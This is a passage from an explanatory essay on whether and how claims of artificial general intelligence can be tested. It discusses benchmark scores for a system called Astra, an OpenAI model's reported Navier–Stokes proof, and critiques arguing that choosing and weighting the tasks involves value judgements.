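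Most of these figures don't translate into DeepMind's levels. Astra's score of 41.4 per cent is the share of tasks it completed, whereas the grid ranks performance by percentile among skilled adults. Astra would rank high if most professionals scored 30 per cent and low if they scored 90. ARC-AGI-3 is easier to interpret because human players tried the same games.

Around the same time, OpenAI also announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had earlier discounted AI proofs partly because some of the problems were merely obscure, an objection that doesn't apply to this one. But a stronger internal model found the solution, and Astra formalised and verified the proof. The AGI Society rightly warned against crediting one system with the combined abilities of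 several.

According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Brundage, far short of the eight they had asked for. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh suggested that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. That fits the view of Morris and colleagues, who expected testers to keep adding tasks. If Walsh is right, there is no agreed standard for judging a claim like Huang's.

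### Who chooses the tasks?

Critics argue that choosing the tasks can't be a purely technical decision. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence with health, since both words imply a view of what is desirable. They criticize Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence for "presuming value-neutrality", or treating a choice about values as mathematics. They also identify at least eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning research, from the variety of a system's tasks to how surprising its successes are. In their view, praising a system as general lets its developers put off deciding what it should be for.

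Morris and colleagues are harder to criticize because they said openly that the tasks should be ones people value. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit them with inviting discussion of disagreements about AGI. But people value different things. A hospice nurse and a software engineer would list different tasks, and a system rated "Competent AGI" on one list might be only "Emerging" on the other. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had earlier described the levels as an attempt at a common language for comparing systems, but that language is less neutral if a few laboratories define its terms.

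Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2025 critique, went further in Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, saying that the term serves as a story people in power can use to promote their own interests. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute noted in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) that companies and governments were making large decisions based on a word whose meaning researchers hotly dispute.

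In *Response to "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence"*, Xu (2024) conceded that the field lacks a clear and serious definition of AGI but denied that the term is meaningless. He argued that "general" has always meant independent of any one domain, in contrast to the special-purpose systems that most researchers were building. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that many important concepts resist precise definition, and that researchers can still make progress by agreeing on measurements. Medicine supports this defence, since doctors disagree about what health is but can still measure blood pressure and compare treatments.

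The defence shows that a value-laden definition can be useful, but the definition still depends on value judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their ten abilities equally and admitted that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 97 per cent and look very close to AGI if only general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, but it would score 27 per cent if only the three kinds of memory counted. Hendrycks and colleagues published all ten scores, so anyone who prefers other weights can calculate a new total.
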